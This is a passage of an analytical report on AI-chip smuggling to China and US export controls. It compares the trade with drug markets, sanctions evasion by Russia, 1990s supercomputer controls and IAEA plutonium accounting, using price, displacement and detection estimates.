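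An increase in chip seizures would be just as hard to interpret. Malaysia's two interceptions in 2026 could reflect better inspections, more smuggling or both. Seizures would be more useful for judging availability if analysts could compare them with the total flow, but they have no reliable estimate of it.

### How similar are chips and cocaine?

The same seizure rate should hurt chip smugglers far more than cocaine traffickers, because cocaine is cheap to replace near its source. In Caulkins and Reuter's figures, a kilogram cost less than $1,500 when it left Colombia and sold for more than $100,000 at retail in Chicago. If the authorities seized a third of shipments near the source, traffickers would lose half a kilogram for every kilogram they delivered. Replacing it would add less than $750 to their costs, or under 1% of the retail price.

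A chip smuggler has to pay the full legal price to replace each seized chip. A smuggler who lost a third of all chips would have to buy 1.5 for each one delivered, which would raise the cost per delivered chip by 50% before any penalties.

In practice, chip smugglers lose a much smaller share of their goods. At a seizure rate of 3%, replacing seized chips would add about 3% to the smuggler's costs. For cocaine, even a 61% seizure rate would add only about 2% to the retail price at those older prices. Because chips are expensive to replace, enforcement has a potential advantage, but BIS and its foreign partners would have to seize many more chips to benefit from it.

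The supply of chips is also easier to monitor than the supply of drugs. Caulkins and Reuter note that when one country suppresses coca or opium production, farmers elsewhere tend to grow more. Smugglers have no other source of advanced Nvidia chips. Every chip comes from a known manufacturer and has a serial number that can link it to its first buyer. Large servers may also need repairs and technical support, which gives the seller another chance to notice that they have moved.

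The closest drug comparison to chips may be the chemicals used to make cocaine, since these also start out as legal industrial products. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* reports that American controls on such chemicals in 1989 and 2006 affected the availability of cocaine. The effects were temporary, and it isn't clear why those controls worked when similar efforts did not.

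Manufacturers' checks can fail. According to Epoch AI, a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia's staff to confirm that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts all 2,400 chips as allegedly diverted by smugglers.

Another difference favors chip smugglers. A heavy drug user may buy more than a thousand times a year, and each purchase gives the police another chance to intervene. A company can buy a server once and use it for years. Caulkins makes a similar distinction between drugs and durable goods such as guns and antiquities, which change hands far less often.

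Durability can also delay the effect of successful enforcement. Afghan opium production fell by 95% in 2023 after the country banned it, but Carpentier said in June 2026 that existing stocks would last until the end of the year and that she expected a major shortage only in 2027. Chinese companies could likewise keep using the chips they already have if smuggling stopped. The delay would matter less in a fast-growing market, since the old chips would soon be a small part of what a competitive AI company needs.

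The biggest difference between drugs and chips may be that reselling smuggled chips is legal in China. The smuggler's extra costs therefore largely end at the Chinese border. By contrast, more than half of cocaine's retail price in 1990 compensated people for the risk of prison or violence, much of it during distribution within the United States.

Caulkins drew on a 2025 workshop of 17 experts on nine illegal markets to see where the risks-and-prices theory applies. The participants thought the theory explained the high prices of money laundering and human smuggling. It worked less well for illegal fishing and wildlife trafficking, where suppliers are less likely to go to prison. The parts of the chip trade that run through Malaysia or Hong Kong may be closer to wildlife trafficking in this respect. An American executive who sells to a front company faces a risk more like that of a drug importer.

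Caulkins also found that illegal businesses usually avoid expensive, fixed equipment because a hostile government can easily find and seize it. Smuggled AI chips, however, end up in large data centers, which are both expensive and fixed. Their owners can make this investment because the Chinese government tolerates the trade, much as some governments protect illegal fishing fleets. Enforcement therefore has to succeed before the chips reach China, even though they might be easy to find afterward.

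### Have resale prices fallen?

If enforcement swamping reduces the risk to each smuggler, competition should reduce the markup. In the earlier example with fixed enforcement capacity, going from 200 to 400 smuggling channels lowers the loss probability from 14% to 7%. With f = 2, the break-even markup falls from 1.5 to about 1.2. A steady decline in the markup as world supply grows would be a warning sign of swamping.

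Too few prices are available to show such a trend. Epoch AI lists three H100 deals with enough detail to calculate a resale price, and the prices are similar, at about $48,000, $50,000 and $51,500 per chip. The markups it reports for two of these deals are very different, at about 1.3 and 2.1.

Nearly all of that difference comes from the assumed legal price, which is $37,500 per chip in one deal and $25,000 in the other. Epoch AI's table uses the same $25,000 figure for two unrelated cases, which suggests that it is a standard assumption rather than what the smuggler paid. If the true legal price was $37,500 in both deals, the higher markup would fall from 2.1 to 1.4. An error that size could easily hide any effect of enforcement.

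Together, these deals and later reports give a very rough price history. The B300 prices are based on Semafor's report of servers selling for nearly $1 million, assuming eight chips per server.

| Gray-market sales in China | Approximate price per H100e |
|---|---|
| Three H100 deals, probably from 2024 | $48,000–$52,000 |
| Sales during the H20 restriction, April to July 2025 | $23,000 |
| B300 servers before the 2026 price rise | $25,000 |
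| B300 servers after the rise | $50,000 |

The drop in the gray-market price between 2024 and 2025 doesn't show that smuggling became less risky, because newer chips supply more compute per dollar everywhere. In Epoch AI's sales data, average legal spending per H100e fell by 38% between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025. That would account for most of the drop, and the markup would have fallen by only about a quarter. Even the fall in the markup is doubtful, because the 2025 price depends on Epoch AI's estimate that $1 billion in sales represented about 24,000 chips.

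According to Epoch AI, the end of the H20 restriction in July 2025 seemed to reduce demand for smuggled chips at first, but it is unclear whether gray-market sales recovered after China itself restricted H20 imports.

The later price increase is harder to reconcile with a falling markup. World supply was still growing quickly in 2026, yet the price of some B300 servers doubled. We can't calculate the markup exactly without a reliable legal price for the same servers. SemiAnalysis found average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 for servers that China imported from Malaysia and Indonesia. If those averages are close to the legal price of a B300 server, the markup rose from 1.1–1.4 to 2.2–2.9. But they cover several kinds of server and may already include some of the smuggler's profit.

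Semafor attributed the price increase to a crackdown on smugglers and soaring demand. If smugglers need a higher price because they face more risk, the crackdown is working as Reuter and Kleiman's theory predicts. If the price rose only because buyers are competing for scarce chips, it gives smugglers a stronger reason to bring in more. Comparing prices for the same server in China and in an unrestricted market such as Singapore would help separate the two causes, because a worldwide shortage should raise both prices, whereas a crackdown should mainly raise the price in China.

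## Where demand goes when one route is closed

If customs officers stopped all smuggling through Malaysia, the Chinese companies buying those chips would still want them, and some of the trade would move to other routes. Criminologists call this displacement. A crackdown can therefore increase seizures and reduce shipments on the route it targets, yet leave Chinese companies with nearly as much compute as before.

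### Three kinds of displacement

Demand for smuggled chips can move in three ways. Smugglers can send the chips through another country. Chinese companies can rent the same kinds of chips in a foreign data center. Or they can buy different chips, such as Huawei chips or H200s sold under an American license.

Rerouting should appear in trade statistics as a fall on one route offset by a rise on another. If shipments through Malaysia fall by 1,000 servers and shipments through Thailand rise by 1,000, the total is unchanged, whereas a real fall in supply lowers the total across all routes. Smugglers often declare servers as something else, which makes these statistics incomplete, so the price gap between China and unrestricted markets can serve as a second check.

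When Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysian data centers, the chips do not appear in China's trade statistics, because they enter Malaysia lawfully and stay there. A fall in smuggling might therefore look like successful enforcement when Chinese companies have switched to renting. Only the data centers' customer records can show whether they have.

Substitute chips can make up for lost supply only if their supplier can produce more. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, extra demand raises its prices and lengthens its waiting list but adds no compute, at least until it expands its factories. A crackdown on smuggling would then reduce buyers' total compute even if everyone who could no longer get smuggled chips ordered from Huawei.

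### Rerouting after the sanctions on Russia

Economists have studied rerouting closely since 2022, when the European Union (EU), the United States and their allies banned many exports to Russia after its invasion of Ukraine. In *The Eurasian roundabout*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023) looked for goods that reached Russia through its neighbors. They used monthly export data reported by the exporting countries for 5,369 product categories from January 2017 to December 2022.

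Direct EU exports to Russia fell sharply after March 2022, while EU exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic rose. Because the sanctions covered only some goods, detailed product data help distinguish evasion from a general boom in these countries. A boom should raise imports of everything, while evasion should mainly raise imports of the goods Russia can no longer buy directly.

A follow-up, *Economic Sanctions and Intermediated Trade* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2025), found a simpler trick. Some goods bound for the three neighbors travel through Russia, and many never leave it. The exporting country recorded these missing shipments, but the declared destination recorded no matching import. Such shipments made up around half of the abnormal exports from the EU and the United Kingdom to the three countries. Chip smugglers have less use for this trick, since servers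 shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia don't need to pass through China.

The neighbors replaced only part of the lost trade. Usov's *EBRD analyses trade flows between Russia, Caucasus and Central Asia* reports that the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), where some of the researchers work, described the evasion as limited in scale. But the route has lasted, and bne IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting* says shipments of some high-priority military components from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia increased in 2025. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to a customs union with Russia, so their goods cross the border without customs inspections.

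Russia also bought from other producers. For example, European exports of diesel trucks to Russia dropped by $102 million, but China more than made up for the loss within a few months. Chinese exports from May to August 2022 were $362 million above their usual level for those months (Javorcik 2023).

Many other goods followed the same pattern as trucks. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?*, found that countries outside the sanctions coalition fully made up for the lost exports in a third of sanctioned products and two-thirds of strategic ones. These are shares of product categories, so they don't mean that Russia recovered two-thirds of its strategic imports. The remaining categories may have recovered anywhere from hardly at all to almost completely.

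The Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute estimated that Russia imported about $8.8 billion worth of "battlefield goods", such as the electronics found in Russian weapons, in the first ten months of 2023. That was only about 10% less than before the sanctions. Russian drones and missiles still contain Western parts, according to FREE Network's *Sanctions enforcement*.

### What rerouting cost Russia

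Dollar figures can make displacement look more complete than it is, because Russia may have paid more for fewer goods. Emlinger and Lefebvre found that Russia's import prices rose 15.7% between the first and second quarters of 2022. They attribute 3% to transport and insurance, while suppliers raised their own prices by an average of 9%. They conclude that exporters mainly increased their profit margins, and that roundabout routes don't explain the overall rise.

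Prices rose much more for the goods that Russia had the most trouble getting. On average, export-controlled products shipped from China to Russia cost 87% more in 2024 than in 2021, while similar goods shipped elsewhere cost 9% more. The price for Russia therefore rose about 70% relative to the price for other buyers. That increase is within the range of markups on smuggled AI chips, which sell for 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, even though the Chinese exporters risked much less than smugglers do.

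Because of these price increases, the dollar value of Russia's imports overstates growth in the quantity imported. Imports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, rose 40% in dollar terms, from $37.8 billion in 2021 to $52.9 billion in 2023, according to Emlinger and Lefebvre. The quantity rose by about 21% if prices rose 15.7%, but fell by about 25% if prices rose 87%. The true change is probably somewhere in between, because the 15.7% increase covers all imports in early 2022, while the 87% increase covers only controlled Chinese goods by 2024.

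Lefebvre (2026), in *The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention*, argues that circumvention is how sanctions burden their target, not a sign that they failed. In this view, the bans made Russian imports more expensive, slower to arrive and possibly worse in quality without stopping them. With a similar price increase, an AI company on a fixed budget would get less compute.

Russia could turn to China, a huge producer outside the sanctions coalition, but China has no comparable supplier of advanced AI chips. Chips may be easier to reroute than Russia's sanctioned imports, however, because AI servers are valuable enough to send by air from almost anywhere. A smuggler who loses one transit country mainly loses the contacts and front companies there.

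### The November 2026 rule

BIS has tried to preempt displacement by closing several routes at once. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers are exempt if they or their ultimate parent company are headquartered in the United States and the seller files reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly.

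The list includes Malaysia and Indonesia, where SemiAnalysis found suspicious server trade, so it covers two routes that smugglers appear to use already. Existing license requirements cover many other countries. But neither the list nor those requirements cover Japan, the Philippines or Taiwan, and prosecutors in Taiwan are already pursuing a case over 74 diverted servers. The Commerce Secretary can add countries when trade moves, but BIS has to notice the move first, and the Russian case suggests that trade can shift within a few months.

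BIS also threatens import restrictions and stricter controls on chip purchases for countries that tolerate evasion. This could limit displacement to other routes more than further inspections would, because it gives governments a reason to police smugglers themselves. Singapore's ministries said in response that they were studying the measure, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

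The license requirement lets officials examine a buyer before the chips ship, whereas nearly all end-use checks take place afterward. But officials have to recognize a front company from its paperwork, which a smuggler can prepare with the review in mind.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for its choice. Nor did BIS estimate how much diversion the new license requirements would stop, compared with better enforcement of the old rules. Without a baseline, it will be hard to tell whether a fall in shipments to Malaysia means less diversion, more diversion through Taiwan, or fewer sales to honest Malaysian companies.

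The exemption for American buyers may also leave a gap. A CBS investigation found that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A license is already required if the ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. It is less clear how BIS would treat a company run from California whose Chinese owners are individuals or own only part of it.

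### Closing the rental market

Until November, a Chinese company could usually rent chips that it wasn't allowed to buy. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS concluded in 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies were renting about 1 million H100 equivalents of compute abroad at the end of 2025, which would be more than smugglers had delivered in total.

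The new rule requires a license to supply chips to any data center in the world if the supplier knows that the data center will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement simply by not asking. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a data center that bought its chips to serve German customers needs a license before it rents a significant amount of that compute to a Chinese company.

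BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. That is tiny compared with what frontier training uses, but many small companies and university groups still fall below it.

A Chinese company could try to stay below the threshold by renting from many data centers. To prevent this, BIS adds together facilities that are networked to work as a unit. If BIS enforces aggregation well, spreading 1 million H100e across sites below the threshold would take more than 1,300 separate data centers. Chips spread this way would also be much less useful for training a single large model, which requires fast connections between chips. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the aggregation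 method key issues for companies to raise in public comments, which BIS will accept until January 19, 2027.

ChinaTalk's estimate implies that at most about 1,300 data centers need licenses to continue their existing rentals, since each one above the threshold provides at least 760 H100e to Chinese customers. The real number is probably far lower, because large companies rent in bulk. These data centers have until February 17, 2027, to obtain licenses.

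The workload will grow with the market, though. If the compute that Chinese companies rent grows 2.5-fold a year and the threshold stays fixed, the upper limit rises to about 3,300 after one year and 8,200 after two. Sales to the five listed countries add to the applications. One application can cover thousands of chips, so the work from these sales depends mainly on the number of buyers and orders. Under the exemption, BIS does not have to review purchases by the American companies that own most of the world's AI compute, but someone still has to read their monthly reports.

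BIS also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online platform shows its users. The chips that run these systems can often train language models too. A Chinese platform could rent thousands of chips for recommendations and use some of them for something else, and to catch this, BIS would need to know what the chips were running.

Closing the rental market could increase smuggling. If Chinese companies lost half of the 1 million H100e they rent and tried to replace a third of the loss with smuggled chips, they would need about 170,000 H100e, more than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling in 2025. Data centers that lost their Chinese customers would also be left with expensive chips, which some owners might rent to other tenants and others might sell to a broker.

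Megaspeed shows how closely renting and smuggling can be connected. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. Whether or not Megaspeed smuggled any of those chips, an intermediary like it already has the hardware and the Chinese customers, so it could move from renting out chips to smuggling them more easily than a new smuggler could start.

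Chinese companies also bought chips for their own overseas subsidiaries. BIS restated in May 2026 that such purchases need a license, but the subsidiaries had reportedly already acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips (Tom's Hardware, *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy*, 2026). *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?* (The Business Standard) reports that the guidance covers future purchases and lets existing data centers keep operating. It also reports concern that Chinese companies will now use front companies instead. Demand would then move from purchases under a poorly enforced rule to outright diversion.

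### Legal chips and the incentive to smuggle

Legal sales should reduce smuggling when the legal chip is close enough in performance to the smuggled one. No company would knowingly pay twice the legal price for a smuggled H200 if it could buy one with a license. But a licensed H200 is a weaker substitute for a smuggled B300, which does about 2.5 times as much work and uses less electricity per unit of work.

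The H20 restriction in 2025 was a short test of where demand goes when one route is closed. Before it, Chinese companies were importing H20s equivalent to roughly 45,000 H100s each quarter. During the three-month restriction, sellers in China sold smuggled chips equivalent to about 43,000 H100s, based on Epoch AI's price estimates. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall after the restriction ended.

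The timing fits displacement, and the two amounts are similar. But the similarity is partly coincidental, because many of those smuggled sales would have happened anyway, and Epoch AI's full-year estimate implies an average of 120,000 smuggled H100e a quarter.

The H200 policy was a larger test in 2026, because few of the licensed chips reached China. Erich Grunewald's figures put the legal supply by November about 440,000 H100e below the forecast for the year. The suspicious trade that SemiAnalysis found would be enough to buy about 500,000 H100e more than the same forecast's figure for smuggled chips.

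On these figures, smuggled chips could have replaced all the missing H200s. The evidence is weak, because it compares a forecast with a customs estimate that may include ordinary servers, and smuggling might have exceeded the forecast for other reasons. It is still plausible that the shortage of H200s increased smuggling, since American permission to sell does little to reduce it if the chips don't arrive.

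China's own import limits, like those on the H20 in 2025, give Huawei a protected market, but they also preserve demand for smuggled Nvidia chips as long as Huawei can't produce enough. If Beijing instead let in all of the nearly 900,000 chips that US officials have approved, and most were H200s, they would supply more compute than smugglers are thought to have delivered by the end of 2025. China could therefore offset even a very successful crackdown on smuggling by changing its own policy.

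The American conditions could later limit legal H200 sales as a substitute for smuggling. The Federal Register text of the January rule caps each product separately at half of its American shipments, so the H200 cap will stop rising when American customers stop buying H200s. Unless BIS then allows a newer chip, legal supply will fall behind the rest of the market and smuggling will become more attractive again.

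Chinese companies may also order chips of their own design from manufacturers abroad. Chris McGuire, an analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware, warned in May that their overseas subsidiaries might be able to order from TSMC. BIS already presumes that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. The November rule leaves manufacturers fewer ways to do so when the designer is based in a country to which exports require a license. This closes a route to substitute chips that customs inspections in Malaysia would not cover.

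### How much access one crackdown removes

If a crackdown removes an amount R from one route and buyers replace a fraction d of it, the net loss is (1 − d)R. The table applies this formula to the roughly 2.9 million H100e that Chinese companies owned in China or rented abroad around the end of 2025. Each result is how much smaller that total would have been if a route had never been available. The Malaysian figure is the 180,000 H100e implied by the gap in customs records for 2024 and 2025.

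| Route closed | Nothing replaced | Half replaced | Four-fifths replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling through Malaysia | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| All smuggling | 23% | 12% | 5% |
| All renting abroad | 35% | 17% | 7% |

For a single transit country, the right-hand column seems the most realistic. Smugglers can reach China from many places, and the Russian case shows that traders find new routes quickly. Even ending all smuggling through Malaysia might therefore reduce Chinese companies' total access by only 1–3%. The 2026 price increase for B300 servers suggests that smugglers don't always replace all of the lost supply, but soaring demand could explain much of the increase.

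A crackdown on renting would deprive Chinese companies of more compute than a crackdown on smuggling, and sooner. Better enforcement against smuggling reduces only future deliveries, but refusing a license to a Malaysian data center could cut off compute that a Chinese company is using today, if the data center complies.

The gain from closing both routes could be much larger than the table suggests. Suppose Chinese companies replace half of any lost compute, but only by switching between smuggling and renting, because Huawei is at capacity and Beijing keeps out the H200. Closing smuggling alone would then reduce their access by 12%, and closing renting alone by 17%. Closing both would reduce it by 58%, twice the sum of the separate effects, because neither route could make up for the other.

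## Two earlier controls that faced growing volumes: 1990s computers and plutonium

BIS also tried to control a fast-growing technology in the 1990s, when it was called the Bureau of Export Administration. It restricted exports of high-performance computers, which governments used to design weapons and break codes, but office servers were quickly approaching the same performance. Nuclear inspectors have faced a related problem with plutonium, because a small percentage error in a large plant's accounts can hide enough material for several bombs.

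### What makes a machine hard to control

The computer controls required exporters to get a license for machines above a performance limit. If the limit was too low, it covered machines that anyone could buy from a dealer. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the Commerce and Defense departments, worked out how low the limit could go. It considered a computer controllable if officials and sellers could track its location and how its owner used it, at a tolerable cost. It treated controllability as a matter of degree, depending mainly on six factors.

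The first factor is the number of machines in use. Manufacturers' estimates of the point at which tracking becomes difficult ranged from about 200 units to several thousand. Price determines how many buyers there are. Below about half a million dollars, a university or corporate department could often pay for a machine from its own budget. Small machines are easier to move and don't need a specially built room. When dealers and resellers handle the sales, no single company tracks a machine from factory to user. Older machines are resold, so Goodman and colleagues assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped. Finally, if owners can add processors themselves, they can turn a computer below the limit into one above it.

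Silicon Graphics' Challenge servers had most of these features. The company had sold several thousand, many of them through third parties. In 1994, one version cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with the maximum of 18. The company was confident it knew where nearly all its machines were, but it couldn't know how many processors each one now contained.

Goodman and colleagues measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). They judged that in mid-1995 the government couldn't effectively control computers below 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. They expected this floor to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

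The limit also had to stay below what important military applications required. One group of applications, including the development of acoustic sensors, required at least about 7,000 Mtops, and another, including military weather forecasting, required at least about 10,000. In 1995, the government could still set a limit that was both enforceable and useful, but the study forecast that the floor would pass both levels within five years.

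Goodman and Wolcott returned to the question with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They concluded that the controls were still viable but had become much weaker. It was getting harder to find applications that were extremely important, that hostile countries would pursue effectively, and that required a computer the United States could still control.

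### A limit that rose a thousandfold

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, traces the history of the limit. In the table, the figures for 1992 and 1994 give the general definition of a high-performance computer, and those from 1996 on are the limits for civilian buyers in about 50 countries, including China and Russia.

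| Change announced | Limit in Mtops |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Officials followed the market, raising the limit almost a thousandfold in ten years, or about double every year. The 2002 increase was reportedly a response to Intel's new Itanium chip, and it allowed sales of a popular server with 32 of the chips. By 2004, a new desktop computer could perform 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, so some ordinary PCs exceeded the limit that had applied to supercomputers in 1996.

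It is hard to judge whether each increase was necessary. The government justified the increases by saying that computers below the new limit had become "widely available" or "uncontrollable", but GAO found no clear definition of either term in the policy, the law or the regulations.

Inspectors fell behind even though the performance limit kept rising. A law passed in 1997 required officials to verify the use of every computer above 2,000 Mtops that American companies exported to the riskier countries. In 1999, Congress tried to reduce the problem by letting the inspection level rise with the performance limit. By January 2002, officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections, including some for computers that were no longer advanced enough to control.

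The best-known diversions involved very few machines. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the license rules, and a Chinese military research institute in Changsha got a Sun computer from a distributor in Hong Kong. The Sun computer was back in the United States before the end of the year. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move the IBM machines to a commercial computing center. A similar outcome seems much less likely for the 157,000 AI chips in Epoch AI's twelve cases.

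Lawful purchases probably weakened the controls more than smuggling did. In December 2000, GAO called the system ineffective because buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. Engineers had already used readily available parts to build clusters of about 70,000 Mtops, two and a half times the limit the president had set in August.

Clusters weren't a perfect substitute. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that they were harder to operate than to build, because staff without the manufacturer's software had to schedule jobs and manage data by hand. But the same officials said that engineers in China and India knew how to build them.

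### What the policy gave up and what it kept

Each increase in the limit allowed more military uses. Goodman and colleagues had concluded in 1995 that basic nuclear weapons design and code-breaking could no longer justify the controls, because computers that anyone could buy were powerful enough for both. About two-thirds of the weapons research and testing programs they examined could run adequately on clusters or networks of such machines. Engineers had designed the F-22, the most advanced American fighter plane, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 Mtops, well below the 1994 limit.

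The government kept control of a small class of unusual machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced Mtops with a measure that counts only high-precision arithmetic and gives three times more weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to a list of numbers at once, than to other processors. Manufacturers built vector supercomputers to order, in small numbers, so officials could still track them.

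Under the new rule, a vector machine needed a license above about 0.8 trillion operations per second, while a cluster of ordinary processors could reach 2.5 trillion before needing one. BIS chose this level partly because China already had fast clusters made of ordinary parts. The measure is still in use, and AMD (2026) publishes the values for its server processors.

Raising the limit kept the licensing workload small by shrinking the part of the market that the government controlled. In fiscal 2004, applications to export computer equipment, software and technology to China covered only $35 million worth of goods, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. American companies exported $780 million worth of computers and components to China that year. The rising limit also let China lawfully buy more powerful computers every few years. Such a limit can help preserve a lead, but it can't keep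 another country below a fixed level of computing power.

BIS's decision in January 2026 to consider licenses for the H200 resembles these earlier increases, but it needs a different justification. In the 1990s, officials could argue that China would get similar computing power anyway.

### Today's AI servers on the same criteria

The table applies the six factors from 1995 to AI servers, using figures from earlier sections.

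| Factor | AI servers today | Controllability by the 1995 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Nvidia sold enough chips for about 126,000 eight-chip servers in the third quarter of 2025, excluding the H20 | Very low |
| Price | About $400,000 for a server with eight H100s | Low |
| Sellers | Server builders, distributors, resellers and cloud companies | Low |
| Age | Companies have used H100s widely since 2023, but the newest chips have been on sale for much less time | Low for older chips |
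| Size | Smugglers can send servers by air, but thousands of them need a data center | Mixed |
| Upgrading | The limit applies to each chip, so buyers can't evade it by adding chips to a small server | Higher than in 1995 |

The number of servers is the clearest problem. Even if only 29% of Nvidia's servers went to buyers outside the five largest owners of AI compute, those buyers would receive about 37,000 in a single quarter. Manufacturers in 1995 expected to lose track after several thousand at most. Many buyers can also afford the price, since half a million dollars in 1995 is roughly $1 million today.

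Controlling chips instead of whole computers fixes part of the problem GAO identified. Chinese companies can still build clusters from chips below the limit, as they did with the H20, but they need more chips, networking equipment and electricity to get the same computing power.

Goodman and colleagues also considered whether a country could get comparable computers elsewhere. In 1995, engineers in China, India and Russia were already building parallel computers from commercially available Western microprocessors. China has no such easy substitute for advanced AI chips. The Institute for Progress expects even Huawei's peak production to fall well short of Chinese demand.

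AI servers have much in common with the machines that Goodman and colleagues considered uncontrollable. But the 1995 study recommended dropping controls on those machines because buyers could get around the rules with little extra money or effort. Buyers of smuggled AI chips, by contrast, pay a substantial markup.

Buyers also need far more chips today than they needed computers in the 1990s. A weapons laboratory could make good use of 16 computers, so losing track of a few machines could defeat the purpose of the controls. Leading AI companies use hundreds of thousands of chips or more. To supply a competitor on that scale, smugglers have to succeed many times, and each shipment gives investigators another chance to find them.

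### How a 1% error can hide ten bombs

Even a small loss of plutonium matters. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rules, which set the objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material.

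A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a country might be able to make one bomb. According to *Unsafeguardable*, the IAEA sets it at 8 kg for plutonium and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month. Some critics think a skilled designer would need less.

Fuel for most power reactors comes in large assemblies that inspectors can count. Reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel, are more difficult because they handle it as liquid and powder. Inspectors have to rely on measurements, and they compare the plutonium that should be in the plant with what they find there. The difference is called material unaccounted for (MUF):

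MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with a measured stock of 520 kg. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 80 kg. Someone may have stolen plutonium, some may be stuck in pipes, or the measurements may be wrong.

For a plant that handles 8 tonnes a year, a measurement uncertainty of 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If the 80 kg is one standard deviation of a normal distribution, inspectors would have to ignore any MUF below about 132 kg to limit false alarms to 5%. The theft of 8 kg would then raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to 6%. The chance of detection would reach 95% only if a thief took about 263 kg, enough for 33 bombs.

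The same 1% uncertainty would be acceptable in a small plant. If the plant handled up to about 243 kg of plutonium a year, inspectors would have a 95% chance of noticing that 8 kg was missing. To have the same chance in the 8-tonne plant, they would need to reduce the uncertainty to 0.03%. Ten times as much plutonium requires measurements that are ten times as precise. Similarly, to hold diverted compute steady, the leakage share must fall as fast as supply grows.

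Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in a 1990 paper that technical and political obstacles kept the IAEA from meeting its detection goals at large plants of this kind. He wrote the paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington research group, and *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* calls it seminal.

### More frequent accounts, seals and design checks

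One response is to close the accounts more often. The 8-tonne plant handles about 667 kg a month, so a 1% uncertainty in a monthly account is only 6.7 kg. If someone took 8 kg in a single month, inspectors would have about a 33% chance of noticing, compared with 6% under annual accounts. But with a 5% false-alarm rate each month, they would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm during the year.

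Monthly accounts are much less useful against slow theft. Someone who takes 8 kg over a year removes only 0.67 kg a month, which again raises the chance of an alarm in any given month from 5% to 6%. Adding up the monthly results helps if the errors are random, because they partly cancel out, but the chance of detection still reaches only about 10%. Errors from a badly calibrated instrument don't cancel out.

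Defenders of safeguards reply that inspectors don't depend on accounting alone. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras and radiation detectors can monitor exits continuously. Inspectors also compare the plant with its design to look for hidden pipes or undeclared exits. A seal works equally well however much plutonium the container holds, so these measures don't weaken with volume the way a measurement with a percentage error does.

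A seal can't confirm that the original measurement of the contents was right, and a camera can fail or miss something. The IAEA Bulletin (1990) also warned that automation and remote handling could make nuclear material harder for inspectors to reach.

The two sides still disagreed in the 2000s. An IAEA advisory group found the agency's inspection criteria "basically sound" and prioritized wider use of integrated safeguards, which combine inspections with broader information about a country's nuclear activities. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* warned against letting this hold back improvements in accounting. The calculations above partly support the warning, because if a seal or camera fails, the accounts of a large plant are unlikely to reveal a theft of 8 kg of plutonium. The calculations show what inspectors could miss, but they are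 not evidence that anyone has taken plutonium.

AI chips should be easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors can count them, but inspectors often can't get to the chips. The IAEA has agreements that let it inspect plants, whereas BIS has no comparable right to inspect every data center that might hold smuggled chips. Nvidia's first audit of Megaspeed left 37% of the company's chips unaccounted for, although Nvidia later said it had found substantially all of them. As with plutonium, the gap was a reason to investigate but didn't prove diversion.

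### Fixed and changing requirements

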